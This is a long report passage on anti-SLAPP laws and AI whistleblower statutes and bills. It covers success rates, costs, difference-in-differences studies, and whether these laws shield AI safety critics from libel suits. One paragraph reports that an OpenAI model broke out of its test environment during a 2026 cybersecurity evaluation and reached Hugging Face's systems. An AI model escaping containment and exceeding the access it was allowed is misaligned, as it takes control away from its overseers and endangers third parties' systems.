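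George Pring and Penelope Canan, who coined the term SLAPP, began counting these suits in the 1980s and collected more than 200 American examples. They counted any civil claim against a private person or group over something the defendant had told the government or the voters about a public issue, whatever the claimant's motive. By that test, a suit over a former AI employee's letter to a state senator would be a SLAPP, but one over a blog post warning chatbot users probably would not. In 1996 Pring and Canan wrote that claimants had filed thousands of SLAPPs in two decades (quoted in Guernsey, Serfling and Yan, *When Speaking Freely Pays*, 2026). No court system kept a list that could be used to check that figure.

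First Amendment Watch, a free-speech project at New York University, counts any case in which a judge cites an anti-SLAPP statute. Its staff searched a legal database for these citations and used AI tools to help analyse the cases, according to 1619 Education, a teaching website. First Amendment Watch's *Introducing The SLAPP Back Initiative* reports 500 cases from 2024 in which a judge ruled on the merits of an anti-SLAPP motion. Judges fully or partly dismissed 49% of these cases, and 66% of the 69 that involved the media, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The SLAPP Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* (2025).

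The magazine calls all 500 cases SLAPPs, although about half of them survived the motion intact. It also quotes a researcher who thinks the database supports the view that most such suits are frivolous. That is true of the media cases at most, and a claim can fail on a motion without being frivolous. But the database also leaves out states with no anti-SLAPP law, so it omits a 2021 suit that almost bankrupted a small Wisconsin newspaper.

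The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE) works with legal experts to judge whether each suit is abusive. It recorded 167 new cases in 2024 and 1,303 since 2010, according to SafeJournalists' *2025 Report*. Italy had 21 of the 2024 cases, the most in Europe, according to Curcio's *Daredevil complaints, Italy remains at the top of the European ranking*. Euronews (2023) reports that individual journalists were the targets in 30% of an earlier set of 820 cases. The other targets included media outlets, activists, NGOs and a few academics, and the claimants were commonly people in positions of power.

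CASE's yearly count of SLAPPs in Europe rose from 27 in 2016 to 166 in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Number of SLAPPs against journalists continues to rise in Europe*. Some of that rise probably comes from more thorough searching. CASE's running total grew by 254 between its last two reports, but only 167 of those cases dated from 2024, and the other 87 were older cases found late. The count also depends on which lawsuits are classified as SLAPPs. Journalists in Croatia faced more than 245 new lawsuits in 2022, but CASE could not verify which were SLAPPs. It counted 161 SLAPPs in all of Europe that year. If half of the Croatian lawsuits had qualified, the European total could have reached about 280.

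### How often motions succeed

Success rates for anti-SLAPP motions vary widely, even within one province.

| Courts and period | Motions decided | Speaker won |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 500 | 49%, including partial wins |
| United States, 2024, media cases only | 69 | 66%, including partial wins |
| Ontario, 2016 to about 2021 | 52 | 38% |
| Ontario and British Columbia, 2023 | 37 | 56% |
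| Ontario, 2024 | All reported decisions | Less than a third |

*Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws* (Schaufele, 2022) gives the oldest Canadian figures, which cover 52 suits. Judges dismissed all five suits brought by property developers but only 15 of the other 47, most of which were libel claims between individuals. The law therefore worked best in the kind of dispute its supporters had in mind, a company suing its local opponents.

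The 2023 figure comes from a report by the media lawyer Ryder Gilliland, which Inforrm's *Canada* (2024) summarises. Companies had brought only 44% of the claims, and all five motions by traditional media succeeded. According to Inforrm, judges found in 57% of cases that the public interest in the speech outweighed the public interest in letting the suit continue. Macnab (2024), in *Anti-SLAPP motions often an expensive endeavour when unsuccessful*, reports 39 decisions and says that judges favoured claimants, not speakers, when weighing these interests in 57% of cases. Inforrm's version fits Gilliland's complaint that speakers had spent about C$100,000 and lost in the other 43%.

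Outcomes had shifted a year later, although the legislature had not changed the test. Ontario judges rejected more than two-thirds of the anti-SLAPP motions in reported 2024 decisions, according to the law firm Lenczner Slaght's *Defamation Year in Review* (2025).

Success rates also depend on how researchers count. Canadaland's *How Anti-SLAPP Laws Work in Canada* describes a British Columbia case in which 12 people asked the judge to dismiss the claims against them. Two succeeded completely, four had mixed results and six failed. A researcher could count this as one decision or twelve. With twelve, the success rate is 17% if only complete successes count, or 50% if mixed results do too.

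An anti-SLAPP law may be working even when few motions succeed. If it deters companies from filing their weakest suits, judges will see a higher share of strong ones and grant fewer motions. For *Canadian Anti-SLAPP Laws in Action* (2022), the law professor Hilary Young interviewed 15 lawyers with experience of these motions, nine of whom mainly represented defendants. Several said the laws had stopped claims or made them settle sooner. One litigator reported starting perhaps no defamation actions since Ontario and British Columbia adopted their laws. Young concluded that the size of this effect is almost impossible to measure, because nobody records the suits claimants decide not to bring.

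### What the motions cost

Ontario's statute requires a hearing within 60 days of the motion. Young's lawyers called this deadline a joke and a legal fiction, and said four to six months or more was realistic. The British Columbia case with 12 applicants had already lasted more than three years. Gilliland found that judges generally heard motions within a year.

Most of Young's lawyers put the low end of a motion's cost at C$10,000 to C$50,000, but complex motions cost C$200,000 or more. In 2023 judges most often awarded winning speakers C$100,000 to C$200,000 in costs, and the largest award was C$273,111. Ontario's appeal court set a C$50,000 guideline that year, but it has had limited effect, since Lenczner Slaght's *Defamation Year in Review* (2026) lists four awards above C$100,000 from 2025. Even "full" costs may not cover the whole bill. One lawyer had seen awards close to 90% of it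 but almost never all of it.

American figures are less complete, and a brief search found no success rate for California alone. The median SLAPP costs about $39,000 to defend, according to an Institute for Free Speech estimate cited by Guernsey and colleagues, though some cost millions. In 2003, the retailer Sharper Image sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a review that called its air purifier ineffective. A court dismissed the suit the next year under California's anti-SLAPP law because Sharper Image could not show that the review was false or the testing invalid, and awarded the publisher $525,000 in legal fees. An AI evaluator with published methods might win in the same way, but few evaluators could cover half a million dollars in legal fees until the ruling.

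These rates change the result of the earlier model, in which a truthful former employee stays silent once a suit becomes too likely. That model assumed that the anti-SLAPP motion always succeeds. In this version, the motion can fail, and the speaker then pays $60,000 for the motion and $300,000 for the rest of the case. The other figures stay the same.

| Chance that the motion succeeds | Expected defence cost if sued | Speaker falls silent once the chance of a suit passes |
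|---|---|---|
| No anti-SLAPP law | $300,000 | 6% |
| 49%, the American average | $189,000 | 10% |
| 66%, the American media rate | $130,000 | 13% |
| 90% | $47,000 | 30% |
| 100% | $12,000 | 63% |

At the average American success rate of 49%, most of the protection disappears. A careful critic with good evidence should do better, because that average includes people who did defame someone. But even a one-in-ten chance of losing the motion halves the threshold, so a predictable test may help speakers more than a generous one that judges apply unevenly.

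### What changed after states adopted a law

Court records cannot show whether people speak more freely, so economists and accounting researchers have looked for changes outside the courtroom. They usually use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an outcome in states that adopted a law with the change over the same years in states that had not. The difference between the two changes measures the law's effect, provided that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law.

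There are many before-and-after studies of anti-SLAPP laws, but few measure speech, and a brief search found none that measured critical research. The closest studies use reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously. Guernsey and colleagues review this work. After a state adopted an anti-SLAPP law, Chemmanur, Rajaiya and Sheng found more reviews and lower average ratings for companies based there, and Jung and colleagues also found more negative ratings. Böke and colleagues found that employees mentioned fraud, safety and discrimination more often. The review doesn't give the size of these changes, so it is unclear whether the laws led many employees to speak more freely or only a few. Lower ratings could also reflect worse workplaces. Glassdoor opened in 2008, so its reviews can't be used to study the effect of California's 1992 law.

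News coverage also became more negative after anti-SLAPP laws were adopted, according to *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk* (Chen, Li and Li, 2025). The study also found a lower risk that a company's share price would suddenly collapse, which often happens when bad news that managers have hidden comes out all at once. *Freedom of expression protection and corporate concealment of bad news* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2026) likewise found fewer crashes, as well as a lower probability of accounting fraud and more press releases in which companies announced bad news themselves. Both results fit the idea that companies find it harder to hide bad news when critics are freer to speak, but neither study directly observed people's decisions to speak.

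Guernsey and colleagues report that Lee's group also found fewer and shorter SLAPPs after states adopted anti-SLAPP laws. This is the most direct evidence that the laws reduce lawsuits, but the group counted libel cases, about six per state each year. A company that switched to a contract or trade-secret claim, as several technology companies have done, would therefore appear to have stopped suing.

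Three studies of company behaviour claim large effects from anti-SLAPP laws. One, by Guernsey and colleagues, examined the cost of equity, the annual return that investors demand for holding a company's shares, using 51,455 yearly observations of listed companies from 1987 to 2023. The cost fell by 0.455 percentage points, from an average of 6.6%, after states adopted anti-SLAPP laws, apparently because investors worried less about hidden problems. The drop was statistically significant, and it vanished when the researchers assigned adoption dates to states at random. If the result is right, companies as a group benefit from laws that protect their critics.

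*Silencing Pollution* (Chen, Ke and Kuang, 2026) examines the toxic chemical releases that companies report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. After a state adopted an anti-SLAPP law, total releases by companies based there fell by about 41%, and releases relative to sales fell by 18%. The study's test statistics imply 95% ranges of roughly 24–55% and 8–28%. Before adoption, companies that later came under a law had followed much the same trend as the others, which supports the comparison.

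The 41% estimate is still hard to believe. Average releases in the same sample fell by only about a third between 1990 and 2019, so the estimate implies that a procedural rule about lawsuits cut releases more within five years than regulation, technology and factory closures together did in three decades. The estimate may be so high partly because the study measures percentage changes, which gives a small polluter as much weight as a large one. Only 3.5% of the observations came from companies already covered by a new law. The sales-adjusted figure is more plausible.

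Bozos and colleagues, in *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, make a better comparison, between workplaces in states that adopted anti-SLAPP laws and workplaces of the same company elsewhere. This removes differences between companies. They found fewer injuries where employees had the new protection, and the decline was larger where the law was stronger. The main remaining problems are that a state may pass other worker protections at about the same time, and that injured employees or their managers may change what they report.

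Schaufele applied the method to 35 Canadian municipalities and found that anti-SLAPP laws reduced construction investment by C$60 million to C$80 million a month (the paper gives both figures) and the number of new single-family homes by 120 a month. An increase in apartment building offset part of the loss. Residents who no longer feared a suit may have blocked or delayed projects. But very few provinces have such laws, so other changes in those provinces could explain the result. For example, Ontario and British Columbia both began taxing foreign home buyers in these years.

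### How far to trust these studies

The American studies mostly assign each company the law of the state where it has its headquarters. Chen, Ke and Kuang defend this by saying that courts usually apply that state's law. But a company can often sue where the critic lives, and a judge there may apply different rules. Guernsey and colleagues answer that mismatches between the assigned law and the law a court applies would hide a real effect rather than create a false one. That is true if the mismatches are random, but they may not be, because some companies may sue where they expect a favourable court.

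A more serious problem is that researchers keep reusing the same few dozen adoption dates. They have also credited anti-SLAPP laws with more corporate innovation (Griffin, Hong and colleagues, *Free Speech, the Right to Petition, and Corporate Innovation*, 2022) and better start-ups (Homroy and Papadimitri, *Legal protections to free speech foster better entrepreneurship*). If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% standard, there is a 64% chance at least one will look significant by luck, and journals are more likely to publish that one. To address this, Chen, Ke and Kuang applied a stricter standard designed for about 20 outcomes, and their results passed.

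Finance researchers earlier drew many conclusions from the dates on which states adopted laws against hostile takeovers, but later work with better methods found little evidence of a material effect. The anti-SLAPP studies mostly use the newer methods, and several find larger effects in states with stronger laws, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. These studies make it likely that the laws allow more bad news to become public, but the exact sizes of the effects are much less certain.

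### The case against the laws

Someone falsely accused by a critic may need the critic's messages to prove their case, but an anti-SLAPP motion usually suspends access to them. The law firm Carter Ledyard objects in *New York's Anti-SLAPP Act* (2026) that New York claimants must meet a heightened standard without discovery, and that judges automatically award fees when a claim fails. It argues that legislators meant the fees for suits brought in bad faith. Some of Young's lawyers made a similar complaint about Canada, where a claimant who defeats the motion normally recovers nothing. One worried about people "genuinely smeared" online who already couldn't afford to sue and now needed even more money.

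Judges let about half of the American claims proceed, which defenders of the laws can cite in their favor. Lenczner Slaght, a law firm that acts for both claimants and defendants, says that Canadian courts generally do not protect false and malicious statements likely to cause serious harm. Neither point shows how many valid claims the motions defeat, because no data set records whether the accusations in dismissed cases were true. Early dismissal also prevents anyone from gathering the evidence that would show whether they were.

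The complaint about cost and delay has better support. Ontario lawyers prepare for an anti-SLAPP motion as if it were a trial, because losing it can end the case or leave damaging findings on the record. Some defendants file one mainly to freeze a claim for a year. One lawyer told Young that when a motion fails, the parties may have spent up to C$300,000 and be "back at square one". In Canadian Lawyer's *Canadian anti-SLAPP laws create costly delays for justice system*, defamation lawyer Howard Winkler says many media outlets now prefer to let a suit run its course. If outlets therefore filed only their strongest motions, that may explain why the media won all five of theirs in 2023.

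In *Anti-SLAPP's unintended consequences*, Young wrote that she had urged other provinces to copy Ontario's law but came to doubt that it was meeting its goals. Eleven of the 15 people she interviewed still thought the law was an improvement, while four thought it was worse than having no law. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario's top court may have raised bar*, judges repeatedly remarked on misuse of anti-SLAPP motions, and Ontario's appeal court has since called for a narrower reading of the law in *Benchwood Builders v. Prescott*. In 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear an appeal in that case, its fourth on anti-SLAPP law in six years.

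Appeals delay cases, but they also help some speakers. In 2023, five anti-SLAPP appeals succeeded in Ontario, and in four of them the court overturned a judge's refusal to dismiss the suit. Without an immediate appeal, those four speakers would have had to continue towards trial. In 2024, claimants won both of the successful appeals.

The laws also protect speakers who could defend themselves without them. Donald Trump invoked Pennsylvania's new statute when the Central Park Five, who were wrongly convicted as teenagers of a 1989 attack, sued him over remarks he made about them during the 2024 campaign. Vick and Prather report that the judge refused to apply it in federal court. An AI developer could try the same defense if it publicly accused a departing researcher of leaking secrets and the researcher sued for libel. The developer could argue that it had spoken on a public issue. In a California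 state court, the researcher would then have to produce evidence before seeing the company's files, and would have to pay the company's legal fees if its motion succeeded. A brief search found no ruling on such a motion by a frontier developer against a safety critic.

Limiting anti-SLAPP laws to genuine bullying requires judges to identify a claimant's motive. In 2012, Illinois's supreme court confined the state's law to suits based solely on the speaker's protected activity. It then found that the law did not cover a claimant who wanted damages for harm to his reputation. Vick and Prather point out that almost every libel claimant can say the same, so a test meant to protect valid claims exempted nearly all claims. A neutral law that sometimes helps the powerful is probably better for critics than one that almost never applies, although the fee rules could distinguish more carefully between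 weak claims and abusive ones.

### Applying the evidence to AI critics

The people in these records are only partly comparable to AI safety critics. Most are journalists, local activists or individuals in private quarrels, and the company studies cover listed companies, including many manufacturers. Other people can often back up a complaint about a manufacturer, because neighbours can smell pollution and an employee who reports a falsified injury log has colleagues who saw the accident. A researcher who warns about a model's hidden behaviour may have only one test result as evidence, which the developer says is confidential.

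The legal claims differ too. All but three of Schaufele's 52 Ontario motions concerned defamation, whereas the documented pressure on AI critics has come through exit agreements and subpoenas. The success rate in libel cases is therefore a poor guide to how a former employee would fare against a contract claim. Court records also leave out the lawyers' letters that persuade people to delete posts. If anti-SLAPP laws make such letters less frightening, more people will keep speaking, but none of these studies measures how many do.

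Researchers cannot use California's statute for a before-and-after study of AI, because it is older than every frontier developer based there, the oldest of which, Google, was founded in 1998. Recent court rulings allow a better comparison. In October 2025, speakers in the Ninth Circuit's federal courts lost their automatic right to an immediate appeal, while those in California's state courts kept it. Researchers could compare how often companies sue critics in each system before and after that date, and check whether companies shift their suits to federal court. They would need to count contract and trade-secret claims as well as libel, and to ask critics about threats that never reached a court.

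## American AI whistleblower laws and bills: do they cover defamation?

An anti-SLAPP law can protect anyone whom a company sues over speech on a public matter. Whistleblower law protects only certain workers, and only when they report certain kinds of information to certain recipients. A report that meets these conditions is called a protected disclosure, and the employer may not retaliate against the worker for making it.

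California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI, and Congress is considering several proposals. Neither the state laws nor the main federal bill makes whistleblowers immune from defamation claims. Most of these laws and bills also protect only reports to officials or managers, so a former employee who criticises a developer on a blog is usually not protected, whether or not a libel suit counts as retaliation.

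### What the states have enacted

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strongest whistleblower rules, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to a summary of the law by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, they may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, and colleagues responsible for managing risk.

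Other California employees must rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law that covers every industry. It protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency or to someone at the company who can deal with the problem. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety policies, section 1102.5 would protect an engineer outside the safety team who reported that her employer, a large developer, had broken its policy. It would not cover reports of dangers that involve no violation of law.

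Neither California provision defines retaliation. In *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (2005), a state appeals court required a worker suing under section 1102.5 to show that the employer's act materially affected the terms and conditions of her employment. Someone whose former employer sues them for libel a year after they leave would struggle to show that.

Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Section 20 closely follows California's rules, protecting the same narrow group of employees when they report to a similar list of recipients. But SB 315 also adds a sentence to the state's general Whistleblower Act, which protects employees in every kind of job. The new section 15(e) bars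 employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act".

Section 15(e) does not specify who must receive a disclosure, so METR concludes that it may protect disclosures to the press or the public. The surrounding text supports this reading. The first three paragraphs of section 15 each name their recipients, such as a court, a government agency or a supervisor, so legislators evidently knew how to limit the audience. A company would reply that section 20 of the same act lists permitted recipients for safety staff, and that this list would be pointless if those staff could go straight to a newspaper under section 15(e).

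The new sentence could matter a great deal. SB 315 forbids a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, so a former employee who accuses a company of misleading the public about such a risk is alleging a violation of the act. But section 15(e) refers to "any violation", while the older paragraphs protect an employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer broke the law. A court might decide that section 15(e) does not protect an employee who honestly but wrongly alleges a violation. Also, most frontier AI staff work in California, where Illinois law would not normally cover them.

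Sources differ on whether New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day as the Illinois law, protects whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act has no whistleblower provisions, while METR's overview lists them among the features the state laws share. The law firm is probably right, since it compared the states specifically on this point and METR does not discuss the RAISE Act separately.

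Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if their employer has broken no law. It covers former employees and many independent contractors. The report must go to a supervisor or a public body, and workers must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

### What Congress is considering

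Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S.1792, in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would ban retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law connected with AI, or failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The ban covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act. The House version, H.R.3460, contains the same ban.

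The bill does not mention the press or the public, so an employee who wants to warn the public would still have good reason to fear retaliation. When the bill appeared, Senator Coons's office (2025) quoted a supporter who said it ensures that AI employees "aren't silenced by a fear of retaliation", which overstates its protection.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the two texts nearly identical. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means senators could call it up later. A brief search found no vote on the amendment or on either version of the bill by December 2026. The bills will lapse when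 this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

A third proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a discussion draft that Representative Jay Obernolte's office published in June. Section 113 is headed "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers", but the draft could also remove existing protection. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a three-year suspension of state laws on AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. General laws would remain in force, so section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should be unaffected. Illinois's section 15(e) might survive but be of little use, because it depends on violations of a suspended act.

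Another House measure, the FRONTIER Act, was waiting for a committee vote in August. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A brief search did not establish whether the FRONTIER Act, or the House's plans of November 2026, would protect whistleblowers.

The table compares the enacted laws with the federal bill. The defence amendment should give much the same answers as the bill.

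| Law or bill | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Does a lawsuit count as retaliation? | Immunity from liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | "Specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, some colleagues | Undefined; doubtful after the job ends | None |
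| California section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies, supervisors, some colleagues | Undefined; doubtful after the job ends | None |
| Illinois SB 315, section 20 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | As in California, plus violations of SB 315 | State emergency agency, attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, some colleagues | Undefined in this section | None |
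| Illinois Whistleblower Act, section 15(e) | Employees generally | "Any violation" of SB 315 | No recipient named | Probably: includes "any non-employment action" that would deter a reasonable worker | None |
| New York section 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Violations of law; "substantial and specific danger" | Supervisors, public bodies | Possibly, if it harms "current or future employment" | None |
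| S.1792 and H.R.3460 | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security weaknesses; federal violations; failure to respond to "substantial and specific danger" | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, some colleagues | Possibly: "threaten", "harass" | None |

In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government, and they conclude that her protection under current law would be unclear. Much would depend on how the law defines a reportable danger. In California she would have had to expect a catastrophe or identify a violation of law, while in New York a substantial and specific danger would have been enough.

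The federal bill would help her, but less than its supporters suggest. In their proposed amendments, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out that the bill protects reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger but does not define an appropriate response. OpenAI could therefore have cited any precaution it had taken, however weak, as appropriate. The bill would not have protected her at all if she had told a reporter instead.

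### Could "threaten" or "harass" cover a libel suit?

S.1792 would bar employers from dismissing, demoting or suspending the people the bill covers, or acting to "threaten, blacklist, harass, or in any other manner discriminate" against them. A lawyer's letter threatening a defamation suit is a threat in the ordinary sense, and a hopeless suit that drags on for years could well be harassment. If the bill covered such letters, it would fill a gap in anti-SLAPP law, which lets a speaker file a motion only after the company sues.

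However, the same sentence requires the discrimination to be "in the terms and conditions of employment or post-employment". A company could argue that this phrase limits the whole list, so that the bill covers a threat to withhold severance pay but not a threat to sue for libel.

The leading case on retaliation outside the workplace is *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). After Sheila White complained of sex discrimination, the railway she worked for moved her to harder work and later suspended her without pay for 37 days. The Supreme Court held that federal discrimination law forbids any retaliation that might well dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining, even if the retaliation is unrelated to her job. Its examples included an employer that had brought false criminal charges against a former employee. A libel suit that costs $300,000 to defend would easily meet this test. In 2016,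 the federal agency that enforces discrimination law included civil suits among its examples of retaliation.

But the Court relied heavily on wording. One clause of the discrimination statute applied only to the terms and conditions of employment, while the retaliation clause had no such limit, and the justices inferred that Congress had omitted it deliberately. S.1792 includes that limit, so the reasoning that helped White would count against a whistleblower whom a company sues for libel.

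She would have two good answers. First, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, contains almost the same sentence, and a federal appeals court applied the *Burlington Northern* test to it anyway. In that 2014 case, Halliburton had revealed a whistleblower's name to his colleagues, who then avoided him. Second, the word "post-employment" does not appear in Sarbanes-Oxley, so it must add something. It most naturally refers to what a company still owes or controls after someone leaves, such as vested equity, which was the subject of OpenAI's exit agreements. A court could read it more broadly to include a suit against a former employee, but the text does not require that.

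### Why a public post changes the answer

Even under the broad reading, the bill covers a lawsuit only if the company sued because of a lawful act on the bill's list. For example, a former employee might tell only a federal agency that her company falsified a safety test. If the company sues her for libel over that report, the connection is obvious, and she has a strong retaliation claim.

Suppose she repeats the accusation on her blog a month later, and the company sues over the blog post alone. To win a retaliation claim, she would have to show that her report to the agency contributed to the decision to sue. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have sued anyway. It often could, because a public accusation of falsified tests is reason enough for a suit. Its explanation would look much weaker if dozens of people had made the same accusation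 and it had sued only the one who went to the government.

If she had posted without telling the agency, the company or Congress, she would have made no protected disclosure and would have no retaliation claim. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors lost on this point after giving a Seattle newspaper information about weak controls on financial data. The Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley protected only reports to the recipients it listed, which did not include the press. S.1792 has a very similar list.

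The bill also forbids retaliation only by an employer, which it defines as someone who pays the worker. If her post names an executive, the executive can still sue her in their own name. She might argue that the company was retaliating "indirectly", which the bill also forbids, but she would need evidence that the company had arranged or paid for the suit. An executive who has been falsely accused should be able to sue, and the bill does not prevent it.

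### The employer's right to sue

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes filing lawsuits. Courts therefore interpret bans on retaliation narrowly when the alleged retaliation is a lawsuit.

*Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983) began when a waitress in Phoenix lost her job after trying to organise a union. She and several colleagues picketed the restaurant and handed out leaflets in which they complained of unwelcome sexual advances and a filthy staff toilet. The restaurant sued them for libel, among other things. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, treated the suit as retaliation and ordered the restaurant to drop it. The Supreme Court held that the Board could halt such a suit only if it was retaliatory and had no reasonable basis in fact or law. If the suit depended on a genuine dispute over the facts, the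 state court had to decide it first.

Labour law protected the waitresses' leaflets, so they were in a better position than an AI critic would be under S.1792. Even so, the Board could not stop the restaurant from suing over the leaflets if its case had a reasonable basis.

*BE&K Construction v. NLRB* (2002) strengthened employers' position. After a building company sued several unions and lost, the Board held that the suit was unlawful because it was both unsuccessful and retaliatory. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a company can bring a reasonable case and still lose. The Court left open whether the law could punish a reasonable suit that a company would not have filed except to impose litigation costs on its opponent, which is almost exactly what a SLAPP is. But in 2007 the Board decided that a suit with a reasonable basis was lawful whatever the motive.

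Both cases concerned labour law, and courts have not settled how far they limit other statutes. In *Darveau v. Detecon* (2008), a federal appeals court applied a similar test under overtime law. An employee had sued for unpaid overtime, and about two weeks later his former employer sued him for fraud. The court let his retaliation claim proceed because he alleged that the fraud suit had both a retaliatory motive and no reasonable basis. A judge applying S.1792 would probably also require both, partly to avoid a constitutional problem.

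Letters threatening a lawsuit have similar protection in the states where most frontier developers are based. DirecTV, a satellite television company, sent thousands of letters that accused people of stealing its signal and threatened to sue them. In *Sosa v. DirecTV* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the right to petition protects such letters unless the threatened suit would be a sham. So "threaten" in S.1792 could cover a letter that makes a baseless libel claim, but probably not one that makes a weak claim supported by some evidence.

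This limit protects companies that have been wronged. If a whistleblower reports a true fact to a regulator and publishes a false claim the next day, the company should still be able to sue over the false claim. But the limit also means that the bill would protect whistleblowers least against arguable suits, which an early motion to dismiss is least likely to end.

Illinois's law avoids the argument over wording because its definition of retaliation incorporates the *Burlington Northern* test and includes "any non-employment action that would dissuade a reasonable worker from disclosing information". Another section covers acts "within or without the workplace".

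Neither Illinois passage makes an exception for lawsuits, so a libel suit would probably count. But the right to petition still applies, so a company with a reasonable case could sue.

In California, a whistleblower who claims that a company's lawsuit was retaliation could have to pay the company's legal fees if the company wins an anti-SLAPP motion against the claim. A retaliation claim over a threatening letter carries the same risk.

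### What winning a retaliation claim would bring

A whistleblower with a good claim under S.1792 would still have to defend the libel suit while her claim was pending. She would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and she could go to federal court if 180 days passed without a final decision. Federal courts generally cannot halt a case in a state court, so the libel suit would continue.

The bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, which are worth little to someone who left the company by choice before it sued her. Compensation for "litigation costs" would be more useful. The phrase most obviously means the cost of bringing the retaliation claim, but she could argue that the cost of defending the libel suit was also part of the harm.

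In the earlier model, a former employee with a 10% chance of being sued expected to lose $32,000 by speaking, which was worth $20,000 to her. If she could later claim back her whole $300,000 defence bill, and the claim itself cost her nothing, she would need at least a 40% chance of winning it for speaking to be worthwhile. That is a lot to expect, since she would probably have to prove that the libel suit was baseless. She would also have to raise the $300,000 before she could claim it back.

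Immunity from liability, by contrast, gives a whistleblower a defence to the libel claim itself. If a judge can decide early that the immunity applies, the whistleblower avoids most of the expense. Congress granted this kind of immunity for trade secrets in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under the act, nobody is liable under trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover defamation claims, disclosures about dangers that break no law, or disclosures to the press.

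### Reports to government are already privileged

Ordinary defamation law often gives whistleblowers more protection for reports to officials than the new AI laws do. Section 47(b) of California's Civil Code grants absolute privilege to statements made in legislative, judicial and other official proceedings. Courts extend the privilege to communications meant to prompt an official investigation, so a safety researcher who writes to a state agency about a falsified test is generally safe from a libel claim over the letter, even if she got something wrong.

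Since 2021 the privilege has not covered a report to a law enforcement agency that accuses someone of a crime if the person reporting knows the accusation is false or recklessly disregards whether it is true. A developer could therefore still sue a former employee who knowingly reported it for a crime it did not commit. The exception matters for SB 53 because the attorney general, one of the law's permitted recipients, is a law enforcement officer. Reports to a manager have only qualified privilege, under section 47(c).

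Section 47(b) does not require employment at the company, so outside evaluators and advocacy groups can use it too, although they usually have no protection against retaliation. SB 315 requires Illinois to create a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, and California's law has a similar requirement. These channels let outsiders send a warning to an official recipient, but each state has its own law of privilege.

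A blog post or press interview falls outside section 47(b), even if it repeats the letter to the agency word for word. In *Rothman v. Jackson* (1996), a California appeals court refused to apply the privilege to statements that the singer Michael Jackson and his representatives had made to the press about an opposing lawyer in a dispute. Jackson's side argued that they were answering accusations connected with litigation, but the court held that the privilege exists to serve the proceedings and that arguing a case in the press does not serve that purpose.

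The distinction makes sense from the company's point of view, because an official can demand documents, hear the company's side and drop a mistaken complaint without publishing it, which blog readers usually can't do. But if the agency lacks the staff or expertise to investigate, the employee's privileged letter may achieve nothing, and she loses the privilege as soon as she tells anyone else.

Section 47(d) provides a partial way round this. It protects fair and true reports of court cases, legislative hearings and other public official proceedings, whether they are published in the press or given to it. An employee who testifies before a committee of the California legislature can therefore tell a newspaper accurately what she said there. But she needs an invitation to testify first, and she has to keep to her testimony when she speaks to the reporter.

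### Two papers that disagree

In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, published two papers on how to write better laws. One contains the amendments to the federal bill by Gitau and colleagues. The other, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), is a general guide by Ganz and Koch, who also worked on the amendments. The papers differ on the two points that matter most to someone facing a libel suit.

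| | Guide | Proposed amendments to S.1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from civil liability | Recommended in one line | Not proposed |
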